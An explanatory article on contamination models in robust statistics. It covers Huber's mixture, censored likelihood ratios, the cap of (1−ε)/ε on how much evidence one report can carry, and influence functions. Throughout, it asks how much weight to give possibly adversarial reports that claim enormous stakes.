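# Contamination models for reports that may come from adversaries

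## What does it mean to assume that some reports come from an adversary?

A contamination model describes data that come mostly from a source the analyst understands and partly from one the analyst does not. The analyst sets an upper limit on the share of data from the second source and works out which conclusions hold whatever those data contain. Statisticians developed these models in the 1960s to handle faulty measurements, but the same mathematics applies to reports from people who may be lying.

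Suppose an agent, such as a government office, receives a warning that millions of people will die unless it acts today. Ignoring a true warning would be a disaster, but acting on a false one wastes money and teaches the sender that such warnings work. The office has no time to check, and knows only that most warnings through this channel are honest and that a few may not be. Here, a report is any message from a source about the state of the world, and the claimed stake, N, is the size of the loss or gain that supposedly depends on the agent's response. The facts limit the N that an honest sender can give, but a dishonest sender can easily write any number.

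### Belief, evidence and stakes

Bayesian probability gives the usual account of how a report should change a belief. The prior is the probability that the agent gives a claim before the report arrives, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which connects them, is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose one in a hundred of a foundry's castings has a crack, and a test comes out positive for 80% of cracked castings and 10% of sound ones. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 8. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a crack, 1 to 99, by this ratio to give posterior odds of 8 to 99, which is a probability of 8/107, or about 7.5%. A casting that tests positive is still probably sound, because cracks are rare.

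Expected value brings in the stakes. To compute it, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If a cracked casting does $1,000 of damage, the expected loss from using an untested one is $10, and from using one that tested positive about $75. Scrapping a $50 casting therefore makes sense only after a positive test. But if a crack does $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $10,000 before anyone has tested anything, and the foundry should scrap the casting at once. A large enough stake can take the place of evidence. This is reasonable when the foundry knows the damage from experience, and much less so when the only authority for the figure is the person who wants the agent to act. (Philosophers discuss the extreme version as Pascal's mugging, where a stranger's bare promise of astronomical value seems to outweigh any doubt.)

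The likelihood ratio also has a weakness because it needs data on both honest and dishonest sources. The 80% and the 10% come from a record of past tests, but an agent may have an equally good record of how honest sources behave and no record of how dishonest ones do.

### Huber's model

Peter Huber, a Swiss statistician, published the standard treatment of this gap in 1964. His model describes what the agent actually receives as a mixture:

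F = (1 − ε)P + εH

P is the distribution of honest reports, meaning the probability of each possible report when the source works as the agent supposes. H is the distribution of contaminating reports. The contamination fraction, ε (epsilon), is the assumed upper limit on the chance that a given report came from H. F is the distribution of all the reports that arrive. Each report comes from P with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from H, and the agent sees the report but not which distribution it came from.

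Stigler (2010), a historian of statistics, credits the creation of robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate departures from their own assumptions, mainly to Huber and the American statistician John Tukey. In 1960, Tukey pointed out how badly the ordinary average can perform when data depart only slightly from the bell-shaped curve that textbooks assumed. Huber turned that observation into a theory. He kept the bell curve as P but assumed that the data followed it only approximately. He left H unknown and took only the number ε as known. How an agent should get that number is a separate problem.

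The model is powerful because H can be any distribution. *Robust statistics*, Loh's 2023 lecture slides, shows what this does to the average. If honest reports average zero, the contaminated average is (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × (the average of H). If ε is 1% and H is concentrated on the value one million, the contaminated average is 10,000, and larger values in H raise it without limit. The median, or middle value, moves far less. If honest reports follow a bell curve and ε is 1%, Loh's formula implies that the median shifts by at most about 0.013 standard deviations, whatever H contains. An agent that knows nothing about H can therefore still draw firm conclusions if it uses a suitable rule.

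Loh gives reasons to doubt that the agent can simply find the bad reports and delete them. Outliers are hard to recognise without a robust estimate to compare them with, and several outliers together can mask one another. Adversaries add a simpler reason, because H may consist of reports that look ordinary. Huber's model never requires the agent to sort honest reports from dishonest ones.

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give an equivalent definition that is often easier to use. A distribution is an ε-contaminated version of P exactly when it gives every possible report at least (1 − ε) times the probability that P gives it. The remaining probability totals ε, and the adversary can put it on any reports. So contamination can greatly increase, in relative terms, the probability of a report that an honest source would almost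 never send, but it can only slightly reduce the probability of the reports that an honest source does send.

The definition also explains why ε works as an upper limit. H can include honest reports, so contamination at 0.5% is the same as contamination at 1% with an H that draws from P half the time. An agent who guards against 1% therefore also guards against any smaller fraction.

*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that ε must also stay below one half for any method to keep its error bounded. At one half, the adversary can send a shifted copy of the honest reports. Half of the data then point to one answer and half to another, and nothing in the data shows which half is honest.

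### Why errors and lies get the same mathematics

Huber had gross errors in mind, such as a misread instrument or a slipped decimal point. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) lists a wider range of causes under the same model, from a data curator's mistakes to deliberate poisoning of a dataset. The model can cover all of these because the analyst proves that a rule's error stays below some bound for every H. That includes the H produced by a typist's slips and the H chosen by a liar who has studied the rule and picked the most damaging reports. The analyst therefore need not know which one is at work, and the liar can't push the error past the bound by knowing the rule.

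The bound should be read differently for typing errors and for adversaries. Typing errors are not chosen to cause harm, so the real damage will usually be smaller than under the worst possible H. With an adversary, the agent should expect something close to the worst H. An adversary may also send more reports once they start to work, whereas a typist's error rate should not depend on the agent's policy. The model holds ε fixed, and the guarantee fails if the true fraction of contaminated reports exceeds it.

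Errors also tend to occur independently across reports, but liars can coordinate and may be able to read the honest reports before writing their own.

### What the adversary may do

Researchers define adversaries by their powers. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines three, and a set of 1,000 reports with ε at 1% illustrates how they differ.

Under Huber contamination, the adversary picks the distribution H, possibly with full knowledge of P and of the agent's rule, and can't influence the reports after that. Each report independently has a 1% chance of coming from H. Out of 1,000 reports, about ten will, though the number could be six or fifteen.

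The oblivious adversary chooses ten positions in the list and writes the ten reports that fill them before the honest reports exist. It can coordinate these reports with one another but cannot adapt them to what the honest sources send.

The strong adversary reads all 1,000 honest reports, then replaces any ten with whatever it likes, so it can remove honest reports as well as insert false ones. If only ten honest sources raised an alarm, it can erase all ten alarms. Blanc and Valiant (2024) point out in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that learning theorists call this adversary "nasty noise".

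An adversary who can read the data before corrupting them can be harder to defend against than one who cannot. Canonne and colleagues showed this for the problem of deciding whether data with a great many dimensions have an average of zero. According to Blanc and Valiant's summary of that result, a task that takes n samples against an adversary who adds data without seeing the rest can take roughly n^(4/3) against one who sees the rest first. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 samples become 10,000. Blanc and Valiant proved that the gap is never worse than polynomial, for any type of corruption. They collect a larger set and run the original method on a random subset of it, so that the adversary cannot tailor its corruptions to the reports the agent will use. Their general bound grows with the fourth power of n, so it is of little practical help, although the number of samples needed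 may be far lower.

In a choice between two fully specified hypotheses, as in the alarm problem, reading the data gives an adversary little advantage. Vallinayagam and colleagues showed that an adversary who reads the data and corrupts a fraction ε of the reports is about as troublesome as a blind one who corrupts a very slightly larger fraction, up to a constant factor in the number of reports needed.

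Which parts of the data an adversary can change can matter more than how much it can see. In regression, the task of estimating how an outcome depends on some inputs, Huber contamination of both inputs and outcomes leaves an error proportional to ε, however much data is collected. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that if only the outcomes can be contaminated, the error can shrink to zero as data accumulate, even with ε held constant. They also found strong evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve this improvement.

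None of the definitions that count corrupted reports work when there is only one report, because 1% of one report rounds down to zero. For a single warning, ε has to be a probability, as it is in Huber's mixture.

### Adding reports and suppressing them

Huber's adversary can add false alarms much more easily than it can suppress real ones. An adversary who intercepts messages might do either. To cover this possibility, statisticians let the reports follow any distribution within total variation distance ε of P. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Huber's *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965) treated two kinds of neighbourhood around the assumed distributions, which Vallinayagam and colleagues identify as the additive mixture and the total-variation version. The strong contamination model,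 in which an adversary can inspect and overwrite a finished dataset, became a standard assumption much later. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) traces it to work from 2016.

In the total variation model, we can picture an adversary who reads each report from the honest source and may replace it, but does so no more than a fraction ε of the time.

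Suppose a forecaster, when honest, warns of a storm on 5% of days, and ε is 10%. Under Huber contamination, an adversary can move the frequency of warnings anywhere between 4.5% and 14.5%. Under total variation contamination, the range is zero to 15%. Vallinayagam and colleagues also study an adversary who can selectively delete reports but not add any. At the same ε, by their definition, that adversary can reduce the frequency to zero but raise it no higher than 5.5%. How easily an adversary can suppress or fabricate rare reports therefore depends on the contamination model, and an agent worried about false claims of enormous stakes cares mainly about fabrication.

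The choice between Huber's version and total variation matters less than these ranges suggest, at least with many reports. Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that distinguishing two hypotheses under total-variation contamination at ε takes no more reports, up to a constant factor, than under Huber contamination at 2ε. The factor of 2 in 2ε cannot be improved in general. The result concerns how many reports are needed to bring the error below a fixed level, such as one in ten, so it does not settle what to do about a single rare report.

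### The alarm case

In a simple example, a catastrophe has a prior probability of one in a million. A source watches for it and either raises an alarm or stays silent. An honest source raises the alarm with probability 0.9 if the catastrophe is real and 0.0001 if it is not. The agent assumes a contamination fraction of 1%. It then receives one alarm, with a claimed stake of N.

This model has an honest distribution for each of the two states of the world, and each has its own contaminating distribution. This follows Huber's 1965 paper, which places a separate neighbourhood around each hypothesis. The adversary may therefore behave differently depending on whether the catastrophe is real, and the agent has to allow for the possibility that the adversary knows. Huber's additive version is enough here because an honest source that sees a real catastrophe raises the alarm nine times in ten, so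 an adversary with a 1% share can do little to suppress the alarm.

The 1% is the chance, before the agent has looked at the report, that an adversary chose it, and it applies to silences as much as to alarms. Once an alarm has arrived, the chance that it is a lie may be much higher. Honest sources almost never raise the alarm when nothing is wrong, while an adversary can do so at every opportunity, so adversaries may account for a far larger share of the alarms than of the reports. The assumed 1% is a hundred times the honest false-alarm rate and ten thousand times the prior probability of the catastrophe. The agent doubts only the source (report contamination) and takes the one-in-a-million prior as correct. Doubting the prior as well would require a different model, which applies ε to the agent's own initial beliefs (prior contamination).

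## How much evidence can a single report carry?

If every source were honest, one alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.0001, or 9,000, and would raise the probability of the catastrophe from one in a million to about 0.9%. Assuming 1% contamination reduces that ratio about a hundredfold. Huber's 1965 paper shows how to calculate the reduction.

### Why one report can override the rest

An agent combines independent reports by multiplying their likelihood ratios. If an honest source would send a given report with probability p1 when the claim is true and p0 when it is false, the report contributes a factor of p1/p0. Huber objected that a single factor at or near zero or infinity can upset the whole calculation, regardless of the other reports.

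In the alarm case, a silence has a ratio of 0.1/0.9999, or about 0.1, so it takes four silences to cancel one alarm. If engineers improve the honest source until it raises a false alarm only once in a trillion times, an alarm's ratio rises to 900 billion, and cancelling it takes twelve silences. If the honest false-alarm rate is exactly zero, no number of silences can cancel an alarm.

The calculation treats honest error as the only source of false alarms, so it gives a forged alarm the same weight as an honest one. The less often honest sources raise false alarms, the more convincing a forged alarm is.

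### Huber's censored ratio

Huber's remedy was to replace each factor with

π(x) = max(c′, min(c″, p1(x)/p0(x)))

where x is the report and c′ and c″ are two fixed numbers, with c′ smaller than c″. Any ratio above c″ counts as c″, any ratio below c′ counts as c′, and ratios in between stay as they are. Huber called this censoring, and many later authors call it clipping. The upper number, c″, is the cap.

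Under censoring, an extreme report still counts in the direction it points, up to the limit, instead of being thrown out as suspicious. Huber remarked that the few reports that disagree with the rest might be the best source of information for improving the model. The limit applies to what the agent should conclude from an alarm alone, and is no reason to leave the alarm uninvestigated.

Huber found values of c′ and c″, which depend on the honest distributions and on ε, that make the censored test minimax. This means that no other test has a smaller worst-case error, where the worst case is taken over everything the adversary is allowed to do.

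### The least favourable pair

Huber found these values by working out the adversary's best strategy. Let P0 be the honest distribution of reports when the claim is false and P1 the honest distribution when it is true. The adversary contaminates both, and does the most harm by making the contaminated distributions as hard as possible to tell apart. Statisticians call the resulting distributions, Q0 and Q1, the least favourable pair.

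When the claim is false, the adversary spends its whole share on the reports that most strongly suggest the claim is true. When the claim is true, it spends its share on the reports that most strongly suggest the claim is false. In symbols, Q0 gives a report the probability

- (1 − ε)p0(x) if p1/p0 is below c″
- (1 − ε)p1(x)/c″ if p1/p0 is c″ or more

and Q1 gives it the probability

- (1 − ε)p1(x) if p1/p0 is above c′
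- c′(1 − ε)p0(x) if p1/p0 is c′ or less.

Dividing Q1's probability by Q0's gives exactly the censored ratio, so the censored test is an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between Q0 and Q1. Vallinayagam and colleagues explain that this reduces a problem with infinitely many possible adversaries to a choice between two known distributions.

Q0 and Q1 are the worst cases for the two kinds of error. For any upper threshold, Q0 is the contaminated version of P0 that gives the highest probability that the product of censored ratios rises above the threshold and the agent wrongly accepts the claim. For any lower threshold, Q1 is the contaminated version of P1 that gives the highest probability that the product falls below the threshold and the agent wrongly rejects the claim.

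Huber's proof covers any number of reports, which matters for an agent who may have one alarm today and five tomorrow. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, shows more generally that a pair of distributions that is least favourable for a single report is also least favourable for any finite number of independent reports. The same pair solves the problem in the limit of infinitely many reports, so an analyst can find it by solving that large-sample problem, which is often easier. The result requires a single-report solution, which Gül notes doesn't exist for neighbourhoods that use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how far apart two distributions are.

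### The equation for the cap

The cap follows from the fact that the probabilities in Q0 must add up to 1:

(1 − ε) × { P0[p1/p0 < c″] + (1/c″) × P1[p1/p0 ≥ c″] } = 1

The term P0[p1/p0 < c″] is the probability that an honest source sends a report too weak to reach the cap when the claim is false. The adversary adds no probability to these reports, so each has its honest probability multiplied by 1 − ε.

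P1[p1/p0 ≥ c″] is the probability that an honest source sends a report strong enough to reach the cap when the claim is true. Dividing it by c″ gives the probability that these reports must have when the claim is false for their ratio to come down to c″. The adversary supplies the difference between this and the probability that an honest source sends them when the claim is false.

In effect, the adversary uses its share ε of the reports to forge the strongest ones, which lowers their ratios to a common level. The cap is that level once the adversary has used its whole share.

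### No report can exceed (1 − ε)/ε

Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, derive a ceiling from this equation. Neither probability inside the braces can be more than 1. Replacing both with 1 can only increase the left side, so

(1 − ε)(1 + 1/c″) ≥ 1

and rearranging gives

c″ ≤ (1 − ε)/ε.

The ceiling is 9 at ε = 10%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. The same steps applied to the lower limit give c′ ≥ ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/99 at ε = 1%. At that ε, no report can count against a claim by more than a factor of 99.

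The most evidence a single report can carry depends only on ε, however good the honest source is. When the claim is true, contamination limits the honest source to sending the strongest report with probability at most 1 − ε, and when the claim is false, the adversary can send that same report with probability ε.

By Bayes' rule, this ceiling means that a single report can bring a claim to even odds only if the claim's prior probability was at least ε. For example, an agent who allows for 1% contamination can't conclude from one report, however impressive, that a claim with a prior probability of one in a thousand is probably true.

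Most reports carry less evidence than the ceiling allows. Gül works through a case where honest reports follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 if the claim is false and on 1 if it is true. At ε = 10%, readings more than about 0.7 from zero are censored. The ordinary likelihood ratio at a reading y is e^(2y), so the cap is about 4, below the ceiling of 9.

### The alarm case solved

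With only two possible reports, the equation is easy to solve. Only the alarm has a ratio above the cap, so the two probabilities inside the braces are 0.9999 and 0.9:

0.99 × (0.9999 + 0.9/c″) = 1

which gives c″ ≈ 88.2. The matching equation for c′ is 0.99 × (0.9 + 0.9999c′) = 1, which gives c′ ≈ 0.110.

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest source, no catastrophe | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Honest source, catastrophe | 0.9 | 0.1 |
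| Ordinary likelihood ratio | 9,000 | 0.100 |
| Least favourable, no catastrophe | 0.0101 | 0.9899 |
| Least favourable, catastrophe | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| Censored likelihood ratio | 88.2 | 0.110 |

One alarm now raises the probability of catastrophe from one in a million to about 0.009%, instead of about 0.9%.

Counting cases makes the result easier to understand. Out of a billion occasions on which a report arrives, the catastrophe is real on 1,000, and these produce 891 alarms if the adversary does its worst. On the other 999,999,000 occasions, honest sources raise about 99,000 false alarms and the adversary raises about 10 million. Only about 0.009% of the roughly 10.1 million alarms are true, because the adversary raises about 99% of the alarms despite choosing only 1% of the reports.

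Once forgeries outnumber honest mistakes, money spent on securing the channel makes an alarm far more informative than money spent on a better detector. If the honest false-alarm rate fell tenfold, to one in 100,000, the alarm's ratio would rise only from 88.2 to about 89.0, because honest errors already cause few of the false alarms. If ε fell tenfold instead, to 0.1%, the ratio would rise to about 817. At ε = 10%, it would be about 8.

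The ratio for silence changes much less, from 0.100 to 0.110, because the adversary can suppress few real alarms. A silent source therefore reassures the agent only slightly less than before.

Gül's results allow a different contamination fraction for each hypothesis, so the effects of fabrication and suppression can be calculated separately. If the agent fears only fabrication, with ε at 1% when nothing is wrong and zero when the catastrophe is real, the alarm's ratio is about 89. If the agent fears only suppression, with the fractions reversed, the ratio is 8,910. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the possibility of fabricated alarms.

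Replacing Huber's mixture with the total variation version, which also lets the adversary remove reports, barely changes the answer. The ratio for an alarm becomes 88.1 and the ratio for silence becomes 0.111. The difference can be larger in other cases, such as Gül's bell-curve example, where a total variation fraction of about 8.9% produces the same limits as a mixture fraction of 10%.

### What the figure of 88 means

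Huber's theorem is about how often a test goes wrong, so using his censored ratio in Bayes' rule, as the calculation above does, needs some justification. The agent doesn't know the true likelihood ratio of an alarm, because that depends on what the adversary does. If the adversary sends an alarm at every opportunity when nothing is wrong and always stays silent when the catastrophe is real, the ratio is 88.2. If it does the reverse, the ratio is slightly above 9,100. The posterior could therefore be anywhere from 0.009% to about 0.9%, and the censored ratio gives the lowest value.

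For a silence, the censored ratio is the top of the range. In both cases the agent takes the value closest to 1, so it counts only the evidence that the adversary cannot fake. Someone who thinks the adversary is probably idle, or has a fair idea of what it wants, may reasonably put the ratio higher. But that requires a judgement about H, and the model was set up for agents who have no basis for one.

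### Several alarms

Further independent alarms can still persuade the agent. Without the cap, two alarms multiply the prior odds by 81 million and bring the probability of catastrophe to about 99%. With the cap, the probability is less than 1% after two alarms, about 41% after three and about 98% after four. The agent therefore needs four alarms instead of two to pass even odds, and a real emergency may not leave time for the extra two.

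Even with a perfect source, three reports would not be enough, because the ceiling of 99, cubed, is 970,299, just short of the million needed.

The calculation assumes that the adversary has an independent 1% chance of controlling each alarm. If one adversary can capture all four sources together, four alarms may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Censoring also reduces the weight of an alarm relative to silences. One alarm outweighed three silences before censoring, but now two silences almost cancel it, leaving a combined ratio of 1.07.

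### When no test can work

As ε rises, the cap falls and the lower limit rises until they meet at 1. At that point every report has a ratio of 1 and gives the agent no evidence. The adversary can then make the reports follow the same distribution whether the claim is true or false, so the two neighbourhoods of contaminated distributions overlap.

According to Rubio and Víšek's *Discriminability of Robust Test Under Heavy Contamination*, testing under Huber's mixture with the same ε on both sides is possible only if the total variation distance between P0 and P1 is greater than ε/(1 − ε). In the alarm case the distance is 0.9 − 0.0001 = 0.8999, so ε must be below about 47%. For the total variation version, Saha and Ramdas require ε to be less than half the distance, or about 45%.

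These limits are close to one half because the honest source is very good. A poor source that raises the alarm in 30% of real emergencies and 10% of false emergencies has a distance of only 0.2. Under Huber's mixture, its reports become worthless once ε reaches one sixth.

Rubio and Víšek point out that this limit doesn't depend on the number of reports. At 20% contamination, a million reports from the poor source could leave the agent with no more evidence than it started with. Below the limit, more reports help, and they let the agent tolerate contamination closer to it. In Rubio and Víšek's model, contamination approaches the limit as the number of reports, n, grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the risk of error settles at a fixed level. So a hundred times as many reports would let an agent work with a gap ten times smaller.

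### Testing as the reports come in

Huber's sequential test multiplies the censored ratios as reports arrive. It accepts the claim when the product reaches an upper threshold and rejects it when the product falls to a lower one. Huber did not say how to set the thresholds for a chosen error rate, but Saha and Ramdas give a method.

The method divides each censored ratio by the largest average value it could have, under any permitted contamination, if the claim were false. Each new report then multiplies the running total by 1 or less on average when the claim is false, whatever the adversary does. The total behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays games that are never in his favour. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α dollars. So if the agent accepts the claim when the total reaches 20, it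 has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting the claim if the claim is false. This guarantee holds even if the agent checks the total after every report and stops whenever it likes.

In the alarm case the divisor is about 1.0001, so the totals hardly change. One alarm brings the total to 88. That is enough to accept the claim at a 5% error rate, but a 1% error rate requires 100. The shortfall at 1% makes sense, because an adversary with a 1% share can produce a false alarm at least 1% of the time.

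An agent can accept the claim at the 5% level even though its posterior probability is only 0.009%. The test limits how often the agent accepts the claim when it is false, but doesn't account for how rarely the claim is true. An agent who wanted its error rate to match the one-in-a-million prior would set the threshold at a million, and would again need four alarms.

The guarantee holds even if the adversary reads all the earlier reports at each step before choosing what to do next, provided that the next report's distribution, given that history, stays within total variation distance ε of the honest one. This is stronger than Huber's result for independent reports, and it matters when a liar can watch which messages have worked.

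### How fast the evidence grows

A method that protects against false claims is of little use if it never accepts true ones, so Saha and Ramdas study how fast the total grows when the claim is true. They prove that, as ε goes to 0, the growth rate approaches the best rate possible without contamination.

Suppose that in the alarm case the catastrophe is real, all the sources happen to be honest, and reports keep arriving. Without censoring, each report multiplies the evidence by about 2,900 on average (the geometric mean, because the factors multiply). Guarding against 0.1% contamination reduces this factor to about 330, and guarding against 1% reduces it to about 45. The factor approaches 2,900 as ε shrinks to zero, but it is still far below that at ε = 0.001 because this is ten times the honest false-alarm rate.

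At a fixed ε their guarantee is looser. At ε = 1%, their bound allows the test's rate to fall below that of the best possible robust test by a factor of about 3.6 per report, but they don't know whether it actually does.

Saha and Ramdas also ran simulations. Honest data followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 if the claim was false and on 1 if it was true. The contamination came from a Cauchy distribution centred on −1 with a scale of 10. This distribution has a very heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rarer only slowly, and half of its values are below −11 or above 9. A reading of 9 multiplies the ordinary likelihood ratio by about 4,900, and a reading of −11 divides it by about 100,000.

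When the claim was false and contamination was 1%, the robust total did not grow, while the ordinary total fluctuated wildly. When the claim was true and contamination was 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the robust total grew steadily, and faster at lower contamination. The ordinary total was erratic even when averaged over ten runs. With no contamination, the ordinary test grew fastest, and the robust test came closer to it as the assumed ε fell.

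The simulations used only ten runs, and the contamination was random noise rather than an attack on the test. They show that the method is stable against large random errors, but the evidence that it protects against deliberate lies comes from the proofs.

### Doing better than the worst case

A test built on the least favourable pair guards against the strongest adversary, so it may be needlessly slow against a weaker one. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, try to recover the lost speed. Their test keeps the protection against false claims, but it uses the earlier reports to estimate what reports will look like if the claim is true, instead of fixing this in advance. It recalculates the two censoring limits each time.

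They prove this for reports that take one of a finite number d of values, with total variation contamination around the distribution of honest reports when the claim is false. In the long run, the evidence grows as fast as it would if the agent had known the true distribution of reports from the start. The agent loses little evidence by having to learn it. With two possible reports, as in the alarm case, the expected loss after n reports (measured on a logarithmic scale) is at most a factor of n + 1 in the total evidence, or about 100 after 100 reports.

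Learning requires a stream of reports, though, so an agent with one alarm cannot do it. Even a stream would barely help in the alarm case. If the honest source behaves as the agent expects, the best achievable growth is still about 45 per report, because the limit comes from the false alarms the adversary could send if nothing were wrong.

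## What happens to a report's influence as its claim grows more extreme?

Most reports about stakes, unlike alarms, include a magnitude. One source may claim that a flood will cost $2 million, and another that it will cost $2 billion. The agent has to combine each figure with other estimates and its own expectations, and decide whether the larger claim should move its conclusion further than the smaller one, equally far, or less far. Each answer corresponds to a standard statistical method, and a liar's most effective lie is different under each method.

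### The influence function

The Swiss statistician Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimate as a function of the whole distribution of reports and studied what is essentially its first derivative. In present notation, the influence of a report with value x is

IF(x) = the limit, as t shrinks to 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tΔ) − T(F)] / t

F is the distribution of reports before contamination, and T(F) is the estimate that a rule produces from it, such as the average. The mixture (1 − t)F + tΔ, where Δ is a distribution that always yields x, is Huber's model with an adversary who always reports x. The influence function measures how far the estimate moves per unit of t when t is tiny.

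For the average, the influence is x − m, where m is the average of F, so it grows without limit as x increases. For the median, the influence depends only on whether x is above or below the middle. If honest reports follow a bell curve, any report above the middle, however far, has an influence of about 1.25 standard deviations. At 1% contamination, the predicted shift in the median is 0.0125 standard deviations, close to the worst case of 0.013 from Loh's formula.

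Statisticians call the largest value of the influence function the gross error sensitivity, and *Weak Moment Methods for Statistical Inference* (2026) follows Hampel in calling a rule B-robust if that value is finite. *Resistant Inference in Instrumental Variable Models* (2024) explains that when it is infinite, the bias can be infinite even if the contaminated share is very small. A finite value gives only the slope of the worst-case bias at zero contamination, and the bias at 10% or 20% contamination can be worse than that slope suggests.

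### Three shapes

Most of these rules are M-estimators. To estimate the centre μ of a set of reports y, measured in standard deviations, the analyst picks the μ at which the scores ψ(y − μ) add up to zero. A report's influence on the estimate is proportional to its score, so the choice of the score function ψ determines how influence changes with the report's distance from μ.

The mean uses ψ(r) = r, where r is the distance from the centre. The median uses only the sign of r. Huber's score follows the mean up to a clipping point c and then stays level:

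ψ(r) = max(min(r, c), −c)

Tukey's biweight score, r(1 − r²/c²)², rises, then falls to zero at distance c and stays there. The table uses the customary constants, which appear in *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024). Each rule has its own units, so values are comparable only within a column.

| Distance from centre | Mean | Median | Huber (c = 1.345) | Tukey (c = 4.685) |
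|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.345 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.345 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.345 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.345 | 0 |

A report's influence on the mean grows without bound as its claim grows more extreme. With the median or Huber's score, the influence is bounded and levels off, and *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) groups both as non-redescending. Tukey's score is redescending, which *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation* (2025) defines as the influence of an outlier tending to zero as the outlier moves to infinity.

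A liar who knows the rule will choose the size of the lie to suit it. With the mean, a bigger lie always has more effect. With Huber's score, the effect stops growing at the clipping point, so an absurd claim works as well as a merely large one. With Tukey's score, an absurd claim has no effect, and the most damaging report lies about 2.1 standard deviations from the centre, where many honest reports also fall. Redescending rules like Tukey's therefore push liars towards claims of a believable size without stopping them from lying, and each such claim can do only limited harm.

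If the reports form two clusters far apart, redescending scores can add up to zero at the centre of either cluster, because the reports in the other cluster are ignored as outliers. The choice between the two answers then has to depend on something besides the reports. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025), which studies Bayesian versions of these rules, finds that the prior is especially important when the score redescends. It also proves that a convex loss whose score grows without limit in both directions gives a posterior that is not robust, so using a prior does not by itself guarantee robustness.

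### What the clipping point does

Huber's rule approaches the median as c shrinks towards zero and the mean as c grows. A smaller c gives more protection against extreme reports but less precision when the reports are honest. If all reports are honest and follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more reports than the mean to reach the same precision, and Huber's rule with c = 1.345 needs about 5% more.

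Huber showed in 1964 that the median has the smallest worst-case bias, and that an estimator with a clipped score has the smallest worst-case variance if the contamination is symmetric. An adversary has no reason to lie symmetrically, and Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) dropped that assumption in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*. They looked for the rule that gives the shortest confidence interval that contains the true centre at least, say, 95% of the time whatever the adversary does.

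A clipped score is almost exactly optimal, with a clipping point c that depends on the contamination rate ε and the number of reports. For 95% intervals at 5% contamination, the best c is about 1.16 with 20 reports and 0.55 with 500. At 25% contamination, it falls from 0.37 to 0.14 over the same range. With few reports, chance errors are the main problem, so the agent should use more of the information in each report. More reports shrink the chance errors but don't reduce the bias, so the agent should lower c, which moves its estimate towards the median.

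Reports can still do harm when their influence is bounded. One simulation study drew ten thousand samples from a bell curve, replaced a share of each with the value 4, and computed ordinary 95% intervals around Huber's estimate with c = 1.345. At 10% contamination, the intervals contained the true centre 91% of the time with 20 reports, 67% with 100 and 39% with 200. At 20% contamination and 200 reports, they essentially never did. In the 10% case, the estimate stays about 0.18 too high however many reports arrive, while the interval around it narrows. An agent that clips its reports but ignores the remaining bias therefore becomes more confident in a wrong answer as reports accumulate.

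### How tails produce the same shapes

A Bayesian agent specifies a probability distribution for the errors in its reports, and that distribution determines the score function. The score is the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls as the error grows.

A bell curve's density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so its score is r and its influence is unbounded. A density that follows a bell curve near the centre and then falls off exponentially has a constant score in the tails, which gives Huber's rule. A heavy-tailed density falls only as a power of distance. If it falls as 1/r⁶, for example, its score is about 6/r far from the centre, so its influence falls back toward zero. Tukey's biweight does not correspond to a proper distribution, because its implied density levels off far from the centre and cannot add up to 1.

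An agent that assumes bell-curve errors will follow an extreme report however far out it is, because it believes that a report 20 standard deviations out is almost impossible unless the true value is also far out. An agent that assumes heavy-tailed errors expects a wild report now and then, so when one arrives, it attributes the extreme value mostly to error.

*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on this idea. For example, suppose an agent with no prior view of the centre receives five ordinary reports, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and a sixth of 25.5. With bell-curve errors, its best estimate is the plain average of all six, 5.5, which is far from every report.

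If the errors follow a standard t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, their density looks like a bell curve in the middle but falls as 1/r⁶ in the tails. The most probable value of the centre is then 1.60 when z is 2. It peaks near 1.79 when z is about 4 and falls to 1.55 by z = 25.5.

The score of this t-distribution, 6r/(5 + r²), explains the return. It gives the pull on the estimate from an observation at distance r, which peaks at 1.34 when r is about 2.2 and falls to 0.25 when r is 24. The estimate is the value at which the pulls cancel, and the total pull of the five ordinary observations changes by about 4.6 for each unit the estimate moves. The sixth observation therefore moves the estimate by about 0.25/4.6, or 0.05, from 1.5 to 1.55.

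### When the report conflicts with the prior

The same reasoning applies to a single report that disagrees with the agent's prior. If the prior and the report are both modelled as bell curves, the posterior is centred between them. With a prior centred on 0, a report of 10 and equal spreads, the agent concludes the answer is about 5, a value supported by neither the prior nor the report.

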